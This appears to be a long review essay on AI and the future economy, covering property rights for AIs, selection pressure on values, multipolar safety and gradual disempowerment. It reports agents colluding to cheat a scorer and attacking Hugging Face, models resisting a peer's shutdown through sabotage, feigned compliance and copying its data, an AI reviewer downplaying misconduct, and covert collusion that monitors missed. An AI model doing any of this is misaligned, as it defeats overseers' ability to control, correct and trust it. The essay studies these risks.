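Some property would also be much more useful than the rest. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a robot factory has no use for a cheap house in Kansas City. The fastest-growing firms may be private companies that ordinary savers can't buy into. Trammell and Patel imagine income inequality reaching 0.95 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Inequality would keep rising after that if the rich saved more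 than others or earned better returns.

They therefore recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital. Taxes would no longer need to preserve people's incentive to work hard, but owners could escape them more easily because a factory without workers can be built almost anywhere. An investor who earns 5% a year and sends all new investment to a country with lower taxes needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the original country. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year. Because capital could move so quickly, the tax would have to be nearly worldwide.

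Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions both the prediction that labour's share will fall to zero and the claim that only a global tax on capital could contain inequality. The economist Tom Holden would tax consumption, because he thinks unequal consumption is what matters. These objections affect which tax to choose, but any tax needs somebody able to collect it. If people could collect one, even a very small tax on such an enormous economy would keep everyone comfortable.

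### How the human share shrinks

The more serious objection is that Trammell and Patel assume the owners will be human. They expect the future to belong to whoever saves the most, invests best and never spends the inheritance. Zvi points out in *Dos Capital* that AIs would be better at all of this than any family trust. If the law let them own property, they would end up with nearly all of it.

Humans' share of wealth could shrink to almost nothing without any theft. Suppose humans start with half of all capital, and their half grows at 3% a year while the machines' half grows at 8%, both compounded continuously. After a century, the human share is about 0.7%, but human capital is 20 times its starting size, so people might be living very well. The change would be much faster in Hanson's economy. If the ems' capital doubled every month and the humans' every two months, after two years humans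 would be about 4,000 times richer but own only 0.02% of all capital.

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives several reasons to expect such a gap, and compares humans to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics and could have paid for the factories. Yet over one or two centuries they lost their dominance, even in countries that had no revolution. The new fortunes came from mills and railways, which landowners understood poorly. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits.

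Humans might try to avoid this by buying a small share of every company, but even today no fund can invest in every start-up, and many of the most profitable firms may not need outside money. Owners also know less than managers about how a firm works. Human shareholders in a company that AIs founded and ran might collect dividends for years without understanding what it did, let alone directing it.

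Humans could lose most of their share of wealth even if only a little passes to AIs at a time. If 1% of human wealth passes to AIs in each round of growth and none comes back, humans keep 37% of their original share after 100 rounds. If half passes in each round, they keep 0.1% after ten. But Beren's argument depends on wealth moving only from humans to AIs. If AIs also paid people 0.1% of their own wealth each round, in taxes or gifts, the human share in the 1% case would settle at about 9% of all wealth. The British aristocracy faced taxes and death duties as well as competition, and some of its families are still very rich, including the Grosvenors, who own much of Mayfair.

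### What protects owners who cannot defend themselves

A pensioner may not mind owning a shrinking share of the world, but would mind losing their house. Zvi quotes Yudkowsky, who compares expecting a superintelligence to respect human title deeds to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

Hanson answered this kind of objection in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He argued that people choosing where to retire do not need a country's citizens to share their values, as long as the citizens respect property. Machines would need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law covered humans, they could live safely in a world they found very strange.

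Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, develops this argument with the example of Alaska. Private and state wealth there comes to about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and easily win the war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and stop investing. An AI that helped to rob humans would have the same worry about the next coalition of AIs. This holds even if the AI doesn't like people, as long as it owns something and can't be sure of always being on the winning side. Assadi wants the law to let AIs own property because an AI that owns nothing has little to lose from a revolt.

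AIs would be less tempted to take human property as the human share of wealth shrank. If humans own half of all wealth, AIs can double theirs by taking it. If humans own 0.7%, taking it all makes the AIs only 0.7% richer. If AIs expect a robbery to cost them 5% of their wealth by making everyone's property less secure, they would rob humans in the first case but not the second. The most dangerous time would therefore come early, once AIs were strong enough to win but humans still owned a lot.

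The argument is weaker if one group can be robbed without frightening the others. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and seized their land, perhaps a quarter of the country's cultivated land. Other landowners still valued their own estates, and many bought monastic land, which they kept even when Mary I restored Catholicism. The monks were easy to tell apart from everyone else and produced little that others could not, which would also be true of humans living on dividends. However, Henry gave most of the monks pensions.

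Assadi discusses two harder cases. The United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s even though the Cherokees had treaties and had adopted modern farming. He argues that this hurt Americans too, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were worse. But Americans' own property stayed secure. He accepts that the British colonisation of Tasmania may have profited the colonists. The colonists shared no legal system with the Tasmanians, who had no authorities to negotiate with, and killed or removed the whole population.

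He concludes that humans would be in most danger if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly confronted them. If AIs joined human firms gradually, AIs and humans would be more like Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach, who are extremely unequal but subject to the same law. He sees only a 5 to 10% chance that AI progress will feed on itself through software alone. That seems low, since some estimates put the research loop close to sustaining itself, and his proposal offers much less protection if he is wrong.

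AIs might also become so good at working together that they no longer need a rule protecting everyone. They could agree to protect only AI property, and trust one another to go no further. Assadi doubts this, because even a perfectly rational agent may hide what it knows or be unable to bind its future self. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the designers of Consensus-1 overcame both problems, although the scenario's author wasn't sure such a deal would hold.

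Trade would give AIs a simpler reason to leave people alone. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if AIs could make contracts and own property, they would gain far more from trading with people than from fighting them. Assadi points out that this requires AIs to want human labour, and that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. AIs' fear of becoming the next target could still protect people who had nothing to sell.

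Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep a say because they could still do a lot of damage, for example with engineered viruses. A reader of their essay objects that viruses kill people, not data centres, and that a state run by machines would see millions of potential terrorists as a reason to control the population more tightly. People who were merely owners would be less threatening, but they would have no remedy if the law changed.

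### Minds that lose what people value

Even machines that respected property might not stay the same. Hanson's ems work very hard, but they also marry, go to church and swear at their colleagues. Caplan asked why anyone would copy people with such rich personal lives. He expected employers to copy humble workaholics who were content to serve. If so, much of Hanson's social detail would be wrong.

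Bostrom had followed this thought further in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). People spend a lot of time on music, jokes, games and parties. These may have helped their ancestors win friends and mates, but a digital mind might be able to prove its worth with a test score. Minds that gave up music would have more time to work and more money to spend on copies. Bostrom also imagined minds that outsourced one mental function after another to specialist software until nobody conscious was left. In *Superintelligence*, he used the phrase "Disneyland without children" for an economy full of technical marvels that no one experiences.

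Even a small disadvantage in growth could nearly eliminate a kind of mind if it lasted. Suppose the population of minds that enjoy music doubles nine times in the period in which the population of minds that only work doubles ten times. If each kind starts with half the total population, music lovers make up about 0.1% after the workers' hundredth doubling. If the workers double once a month, that takes about eight years. The era Hanson describes would end much sooner, and after two years music lovers would still make up about 16%.

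Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks farming may have spread through this kind of competition. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. No one could have made a different choice for humanity as a whole.

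The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks worries that competition will favor selfish AIs. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), he argues that companies and armies will adopt whichever AIs give them an edge, including AIs that deceive people and gather power. The AIs don't have to want to spread for selection to occur. It requires only that AIs differ from one another, that new AIs resemble the ones they came from, and that the differences affect which AIs spread.

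Developers already meet these conditions to some extent when they build each model from what worked in the last. But they also deliberately choose what to build. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) accepts that ruthless minds would probably win if someone drew equally intelligent agents at random from every possible design and let them compete. But it argues that the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of models such as Claude, because training is so expensive that developers will try only a tiny fraction of possible designs.

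Hanson likewise thinks brains are too complicated for anyone to remove a large human ability without damaging something else. He expects ems to be less interested in art, sex or parenthood, but still capable of them. AI software may be easier to rearrange than brains. And a developer who deliberately kept a kind trait that was expensive to keep would still have to compete with rivals who had removed it.

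### Keeping values while competing

A far-sighted mind might keep its values by waiting to act on them. A mind that loves music could work as hard as its rivals for 100 doublings, then spend its half of the world's resources on concerts. It would lose nothing by waiting, provided it did not age, forget or change its mind. Competition would then select for patience without affecting what the patient minds eventually wanted.

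Some values can't be postponed, however. According to notes by Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk "Can goodness compete?" listed several competitive disadvantages, including those that values impose directly, for example by forbidding certain acts. A mind that refuses to lie has to refuse even when a lie would win it a contract today, and one that cares about living people has to feed them this year. Feeding them might take so few resources that the mind could stay competitive, but honesty might put it at a disadvantage every day. Postponement also works only if the competition eventually ends, and it might not if settlers spreading through space always have another star to reach.

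Law could remove the advantage of ruthless minds, for example by making fraud unprofitable or limiting how fast anyone may copy themselves. Assadi considers what might make such limits hold worldwide. A world government could impose them, as a singleton would, or independent states could enforce a treaty. If defence were much easier than attack, a community could also ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If competition would decide the future when all three are missing, the chance that it does is at least the chance that none of them appears. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no effective treaty in that case, and a 50% chance of no strong defence if both are missing should put the chance that competition decides the future at 18% or more.

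Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, questions whether competition destroys values, since human values came out of fierce competition. Groups whose members help one another beat groups whose members don't. Affection helps people cooperate, and anger makes them punish cheats. Competition also doesn't always leave a single winner. Plankton compete in nearly uniform water, yet many kinds coexist, partly because any kind that becomes common creates an opening for others that exploit that kind.

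Beren lists conditions for this to happen among AIs. The AIs must have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated, and have something to gain from trade. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, since an agent that could would not need a rule against stealing. An AI that merged with its partners, or could read their minds perfectly, might cooperate very well without anything like loyalty or trust.

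A commenter on the LessWrong version of Beren's *When does competition lead to recognisable values* doubts that these cooperative drives are what people are afraid of losing. AIs could keep their promises to one another and still have no interest in music or in humans. Humans would also fail Beren's first condition, roughly equal power, so a society of AIs could develop a strict sense of fairness that did not extend to humans.

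In the 2024 essay, Beren wants to prevent AIs from ever forming populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. People could still use agents for limited tasks under human instruction. Beren's plan conflicts with Assadi's proposal to let AIs own property and earn wages, because those AIs could pay for their own copies. Assadi would accept that to give AIs a reason to obey the law. Beren thinks there is little commercial reason to build fully independent agents, but worries that economic pressure could gradually produce them.

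## Whether rival AIs would keep each other in check

Several writers think people would be safer with rival superintelligences than with just one, because the rivals might stop each other from acting against people even if none of them cared about people. Whether this is right depends mostly on how many of the AIs are aligned with humanity and how much harm the others could still do.

### Why several might be safer than one

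In a draft paper called "The Polarity Problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer if a great many AIs survived than if one defeated all the others. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI wins, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a great many survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly, so people are almost certain to have some powerful advocates.

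They add that people could have influence as part of a coalition even if most AIs were unfriendly, as small states do in international politics. Suppose two blocs of AIs hold 49% and 48% of the world's power, and people hold 3%. Either bloc would have a majority if people joined it, so both would have reason to seek their support. But if one bloc held 55%, neither would gain much from an alliance with people.

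*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) argues that rival AIs could protect people without needing their help. An AI might block a rival's plan to exterminate people simply because the rival would gain more from it. A similar rivalry helped Siam stay independent in the nineteenth century. Britain held Burma and France held Indochina, and each preferred an independent Siam to one ruled by the other, although Siam had to give up a lot of territory to both.

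Wu also hopes that people could recover some strength while the AIs were busy with one another, much as a fisherman in a Chinese proverb catches both a snipe and a clam because they are locked in a fight. Friendly AIs would also benefit from having equals. If one decided to make everyone happy with drugs, the others could stop it and repair the damage, but nobody could correct an AI that ruled alone.

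Wu defines multi-AI competition as a situation in which the AIs have different goals and none can destroy or control another. That definition assumes much of what people would need to be safe, because no AI can successfully attack the others and their different goals make a common plan less likely.

Duettmann's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* weighs the danger of weak outside scrutiny under a single AI power against the danger of races between several, much as in the debate over merging AI projects. It also warns that a single organisation in charge of AI would give attackers one target. Duettmann claims that people have explored the multipolar future too little, but not that several AI powers would necessarily be safer.

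### Ten AIs compared with one

The 10% example leaves open what share of AIs must be aligned to keep people safe. If a tenth of a large population is aligned and a tenth is enough, people are safe. If half must be aligned, people are almost certainly lost, and they would have done better with a single AI that had a 10% chance of being aligned.

The same thing happens with ten AIs. Suppose each is aligned with chance p, independently of the others, and all ten are equally strong. The chance that exactly k of them are aligned is

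C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k AIs from ten. If people need at least five aligned AIs, their chance of being safe is the sum of this expression for k from 5 to 10.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | Safe with one AI | Safe with ten, if one aligned AI is enough | Safe with ten, if people need five | Safe with ten, if people need all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
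| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 15% | 6 in a million |
| 70% | 70% | Over 99.99% | 95% | 3% |

If people need at least five of ten AIs to be aligned, ten AIs are much safer than one when alignment usually works, and much more dangerous when it usually fails. The two are about equally safe when each AI has a 42% chance of being aligned. If alignment usually fails, having more AIs reduces the risk only if a small aligned minority can protect everyone.

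If a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe, each additional AI makes people less safe. Even if ten AIs each had an independent 99% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten were aligned would be only about 90%.

### Which assumption is closest to the truth

The number of aligned AIs that people need depends largely on the offence-defence balance. If defending is much easier than attacking, one aligned AI out of ten might be able to protect people from the other nine, given a fair share of the world's resources. If attacking is much easier, people may need all ten to be aligned.

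The balance between attack and defense is probably different for software and for biology. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work suggesting that cyberattackers have the advantage when neither side invests much, but may lose it as both invest more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. The defender has a 99% chance of missing the flaw the attacker found. If both sides can find all 100, the defender can repair them all before an attack. Very capable AIs could therefore make software safer than it is today.

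People can't repair their bodies the same way. A defender facing a new virus has to detect it, develop a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people, while the attacker may need only one release. Machines don't catch viruses that infect people, so an AI could be well protected against its rivals while people remained exposed to all of them. The rivals might have little reason to retaliate for an attack that left them unharmed.

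The table also assumes that the AIs fail independently. If all ten share the same flaws, either all are aligned or none are, so ten are as safe as one. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the industry's standard training method is equally likely to work well, giving each AI a 90% chance of being aligned, or badly, giving each a 50% chance. Each AI still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that at least five are aligned falls from 95% to 81%.

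Shared flaws would help if one misaligned AI could ruin everyone. In the same example, the chance that all ten are aligned rises from 3% to 17%, because the AIs tend to succeed or fail together.

Safety also depends on how evenly power is divided among the AIs. Suppose one of ten AIs has 40% of the power, the other nine share the rest equally, and people are safe if aligned AIs hold at least half of the total. If each AI has a 70% chance of being aligned, people have about a 76% chance of being safe, which is only slightly better than the 70% chance with a single AI. If one AI has more than half of the power, people's safety depends only on whether that AI is aligned.

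The assumption that rival AIs would be about equally strong fits the close race between today's leading developers fairly well. The assumption that they would fail independently fits less well, because developers use similar methods, train on much of the same human writing and hire one another's staff.

### Whether a balance would last

A group of rivals can protect people only while it remains a group. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the moment at which the first powerful AI could disable the second. Let A be the time it takes to prepare an attack, D the time it takes to prepare a defence, and L the second AI's lag behind the first. The leader wins if

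A < L + D

Suppose the leading AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a rival 15 days behind it needs 3 days to prepare a defence. The rival is ready on day 18, well before the attack. If the rival is instead 60 days behind and the attack takes only 6 days to prepare, the leader can strike long before the defence is ready. The leading model in today's race has typically held its place for about seven weeks. With a lag that long and a three-day defence, any attack that took less than 52 days to prepare would succeed.

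The inequality doesn't include how fast AIs become powerful, because the model assumes both AIs take the same time to do so. Faster progress could still affect the result by shortening the time needed for an attack.

An AI that could attack might decide not to. In the two philosophers' fuller model, each AI weighs the value of victory against the harm it would suffer from failure, and the leader usually attacks unless that harm would be very large. An AI that can't tell whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, since a hidden leader might strike while it prepares its own attack. Having more rivals also makes attacking less attractive. If an AI faces nine rivals and has an independent 90% chance of disabling each one, its chance of disabling all nine is only 39%, even if they don't form a coalition against it.

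But a growing number of rivals could push an AI to attack sooner. Suppose it has a 1% chance of defeating everyone it faces today. If waiting a year would double its strength but triple the opposition, it may do better to attack now. Early failed attacks might warn people, although some could still kill a great many.

### War with people in the way

A stable balance between AIs could still involve a lot of fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people might become a "civilian casualty" of a long war that no AI could win. They think several AIs are safer only if such conflict is rare enough, and they acknowledge that otherwise a one-time risk on a single AI could be better.

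Whether one AI or several would be safer depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose a single AI has a 30% chance of destroying humanity when it takes power, but is harmless afterward if humanity survives. With several AIs, there is no initial risk, but each year there is a 1% chance of a war that kills everyone. The total risk from several AIs passes 30% after about 36 years and reaches 63% after a century. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the total takes more than 350 years to reach 30%. People who prefer several AIs therefore need some reason to expect the risk of war to keep falling, such as a treaty that the AIs can enforce on one another.

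African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* treats nuclear weapons as a hopeful precedent. They have been used in war only when a single country had them. After the Soviet Union caught up with the United States, each could destroy the other, and the two eventually helped set up inspections and limits on the spread of the weapons. The article suggests that near equality in AI between China and the United States could likewise make an agreement possible.

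The Cold War precedent is encouraging for the two powers but less so for bystanders. The Americans and Soviets avoided a direct war, yet millions of people died in Korea, Vietnam and Angola, where the two powers supported opposite sides. The threat of retaliation protects those who can retaliate or have an ally willing to do it for them, and in a world run by machines, people might have neither the means to retaliate nor such an ally.

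### Rivals that act together

Rival AIs might also find that they can gain more by taking from people than from one another. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each worried that one of the others would become too strong. They kept the balance by taking land from Poland together, and by 1795 they had taken all of it. Their rivalry did not protect Poland, and they did not have to trust one another very much to divide it.

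AIs with very different aims could share an interest in escaping human control. One might want to build telescopes and another to calculate pi, but both could do more if people stopped restricting them. They could cooperate to remove the restrictions first and fight over the results later. Expecting that fight would make them uneasy partners, though, and people could offer to reward them for informing on each other.

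*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes several kinds of AI informer. Some would be ordinary participants who earn a bounty for reporting suspicious behaviour. Others would only watch and have no stake in the activity. A third group would deliberately disturb the system to see whether the suspects kept coordinating. None has to be right every time. If an agent gains 10 from an undetected scheme but loses 100 if caught, the scheme has a negative expected payoff once the chance of detection exceeds about 9%.

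Rewards for informing should work best against plots with many members. Suppose ten AIs plan to divide a prize worth 100 equally, with a 40% chance of success. Each can expect to gain 4, so a reward of 5 for informing would tempt any of them. With only two plotters, each could expect 20 and would ignore the reward. People would also have to offer something an AI wanted, and the AI would have to trust them to deliver it.

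Collusion between agents may be hard to detect even when people can read everything they write. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) describes an experiment on how language-model agents find partners for a forbidden scheme before they know whom to trust. The agents recognised one another through hints in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without being told to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

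A stricter monitor would catch more collusion, but it would also flag more innocent agents. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 exchanges are collusive, and a monitor catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. People would soon stop taking the alarms seriously unless they had an easy way to check them.

### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

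The largest known case of AI agents acting together without permission happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately. Some of them found a way to communicate, and many later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found over six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

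Most of the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. They mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject an obvious cheat, and they hoped Hugging Face's systems held information about the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave finding this information as a reason and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI sorted these reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

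The agents cooperated much better than a group of selfish strangers would. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and the investigators saw no sign of free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to learn something useful to the rest. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated to do this, but others pressed it until it agreed.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been in contact with the group for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using unauthorised access but avoided actions that might damage Hugging Face's machines.

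That 90% doesn't describe AI agents in general. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most of the 1,200 that found the group were already looking for a way round an impossible task. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, so they may have taken requests from strangers as legitimate instructions. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, adds that the agents were nearly always trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

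The attack still shows that separating agents and giving each its own task may not stop them from working together, and that agents can organise themselves without a human leader. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with its orders. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

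It reveals much less about rivals. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. They all faced the same scorer, and one agent's success did not make another fail. A competing agent might have kept its discoveries secret, sold them or reported the others. The investigators found only rare cases of trading, in which one agent offered help in return for help.

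### Whether models inform on each other or protect each other

AIs can check one another only if an AI that discovers another's misconduct is willing to act against it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* suggests that some models are reluctant. The researchers gave models tasks in which following instructions would lead to another AI's shutdown. In one case, which Toback (2026) describes in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, a fictional company told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to take a server out of service.

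The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the makers of the Chinese models GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. All eight sometimes protected another model, although nobody had asked them to. Their methods included making deliberate mistakes in their answers, disabling a shutdown process, pretending to follow their instructions and copying another model's data elsewhere.

According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be imitating people, who often protect their families and even strangers, or may have a general reluctance to harm other agents. The researchers also raise the possibility of something like solidarity among AIs. A model reluctant to harm any agent might protect people as readily as machines, but one that favours machines would be a poor guard against them.

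It would help to know whether the models protect people from comparable threats at the same rate, and whether they still protect a machine that is hurting someone. A model that saves another, harmless model from deletion may be disobeying, but it isn't conspiring with it. The models also had nothing to gain from the other's removal, and a rival that would take over the other's customers or computers might behave differently.

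The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an unplanned example of one AI checking others. Wijk and his colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack.

The investigators found that the AI reviewer often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. When an agent had misled Hugging Face about what it was doing, the reviewer failed to say plainly that this was malicious. A second copy of the reviewer then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either copy was lying, but they couldn't rule out deliberate deception in some of the analysis. They relied on an AI because they couldn't have read so much in the time without one.

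### How many powers a thousand copies make

A thousand copies of one model are separate programs, but they may act as one power if they have the same goals. They are also likely to make the same mistakes, so if one copy misses a flaw in a plan, the other 999 may miss it too.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If n judges are equally reliable, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two, their average judgement is only as reliable as that of

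n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten. Adding a million more copies would hardly change either number, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. Ten models from different developers with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth about five independent judges, which is more than a thousand copies of one model with a correlation of 0.5.

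Copies don't always behave identically. In July they had different tasks, histories and amounts of time left, and one refused to take part when hundreds joined. Some overwrote shared work after being asked to wait. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages with a code that proved who wrote them. At least 19 did this by the end of 13 July, and together they sent 429 signed messages. So even copies that trusted one another had to work to coordinate, and people might sometimes be able to exploit their mistakes.

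However, the agents' different tasks did not make them rivals, because a general way to cheat would have helped them all. Copies working for competing companies might have more reason to oppose one another, since each would follow its own company's orders. If two firms on opposite sides of a lawsuit rent the same model, they can expect each copy to argue for its own client. But if the model had a hidden aim of its own, both copies would share it and could cooperate despite the lawsuit.

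The more important question is how similar models from different developers would be. The peer-preservation results suggest that a tendency nobody asked for can appear in models from six developers. They do not show how closely the models' failures match, or whether the models would take the same side in a real conflict. A more direct test would make models from different companies compete for something useful to each, give one of them a chance to join a scheme against people, and reward any model that reported the scheme.

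Even a good result would apply only to the models tested. Developers can make their systems less likely to fail in the same ways by using different data and training methods, and by having a competitor's model inspect their own. But they also copy methods that work and may train new models on the output of existing ones, so the number of independent AIs could fall even as more companies sell AI.

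## Control lost by degrees

Even if rival AIs kept one another in check, people might still lose control by giving it away themselves. For example, a company might replace its managers with software that does the job better, and a ministry might let a model draft its regulations. Nobody seizes power, and each change makes sense to whoever makes it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that enough changes like these could permanently end people's influence over the institutions they live under, and might even lead to human extinction.

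Voters can dismiss a government, and customers can boycott a firm. Economies, states and cultures have also had to meet people's needs because they couldn't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than votes and boycotts do. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without workers.

### What work, taxes and attention secure

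Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. About 60% of national output goes to labour, a share that Kulveit and colleagues say has been stable for over a century. Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she can afford it because she is paid for her own work. If machines did the work, most people would lose their wages, firms would have less reason to make what people want, and a strike would no longer hurt anyone. AI systems would also make more of the decisions people make now, such as which supplier to use or where to invest.

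People might still get richer. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live on investments or state payments while most of the economy turns to activities that have nothing to do with them, such as calculations no human understands. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people need. Food could become unaffordable even as the low cost of thinking kept entertainment cheap.

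Governments depend on workers for tax revenue. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics*, personal income tax and social security contributions each provide about a quarter of tax revenue in the average member country. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and other income from property, so taxes on work probably provide a little less than half. Workers also pay a good deal of sales tax out of their wages.

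A state that lives on such taxes does better if its people are healthy, skilled and fairly willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped spread schooling and political rights, even under dictatorships. South Korea and Taiwan educated their people and became democracies about two generations later. War could have a similar effect. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration" in an interview with Robert Wiblin, and says it arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

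Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government depends less on its people. They tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that taxed AI companies, and had replaced its soldiers and officials with machines, would need its people even less. Norway is a partial exception because it has remained thoroughly democratic since finding oil in 1969, but it was already a democracy and still taxes people's pay heavily.

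Cultures have needed people to pass them on. The Shakers, a Christian sect in the United States, required celibacy, so they had to recruit every new member. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful now. Many harmful ideas have spread, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas that badly damaged their followers usually died out with them. AIs could keep such ideas going without any human followers.

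Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a small example. In early 2023, it sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can make models from other companies behave like Sydney too. The harm was slight, but the persona spread partly because models could easily imitate it.

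Human culture could also flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### How one loss leads to another

People normally use one institution to correct another. If firms sell dangerous products, for example, voters can ask the government to regulate them. But firms can also sway governments and the public, as tobacco companies did with their money for decades. AI companies have similar reasons to oppose rules that would reduce their profits.

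Solving one problem can also create a weakness elsewhere. Suppose a government collects $15,000 a year from a worker and spends $12,000 on her. If she emigrates, it loses $3,000 a year. Now suppose she has lost her job and the government pays her $30,000 a year out of taxes on AI companies. If she leaves, it saves $30,000 a year. The payments solve her money problem, but she has lost her leverage over the government, which now has some over her.

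The same thing happens if people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content. Officials would then decide what citizens may read and hear, which would make it harder for citizens to hold them to account. Giving voters more direct power over the state would help, but also leave the state more exposed to whatever was shaping voters' opinions.

Expectations can speed up the process. If students think AI will soon do most accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms will then need AI because they can't find enough people.

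### Getting what can be measured

Kulveit and colleagues built on older work. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano expected machine learning to be much better at reaching goals that are quick to measure than at reaching the goals people really have. For example, a campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

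Police could halve the number of reported burglaries by preventing burglaries, or by making them so tedious to report that victims give up. A system rewarded only for lowering the number will take whichever route is easier. Christiano expects people to notice such problems and choose better measures for a while, until correcting the measures becomes too complicated for them and they automate that as well. Any states that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer.

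Christiano also describes a more violent ending, similar to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which many systems stop behaving well after a war or cyberattack has made recovery impossible. Unlike the slow decline before it, this ending requires machines with aims of their own.

### A chain of companies that no longer needs people

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a more concrete story. Software firms start selling an assistant that studies a company's cash flow and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover it can do nearly all their work, and companies that keep human managers fall behind.

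The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, close deals faster than the others and trade more and more with one another. With robot factories, they can soon make almost anything without outside help. One of them develops a version of the assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies' human staff have left with generous retirement packages.

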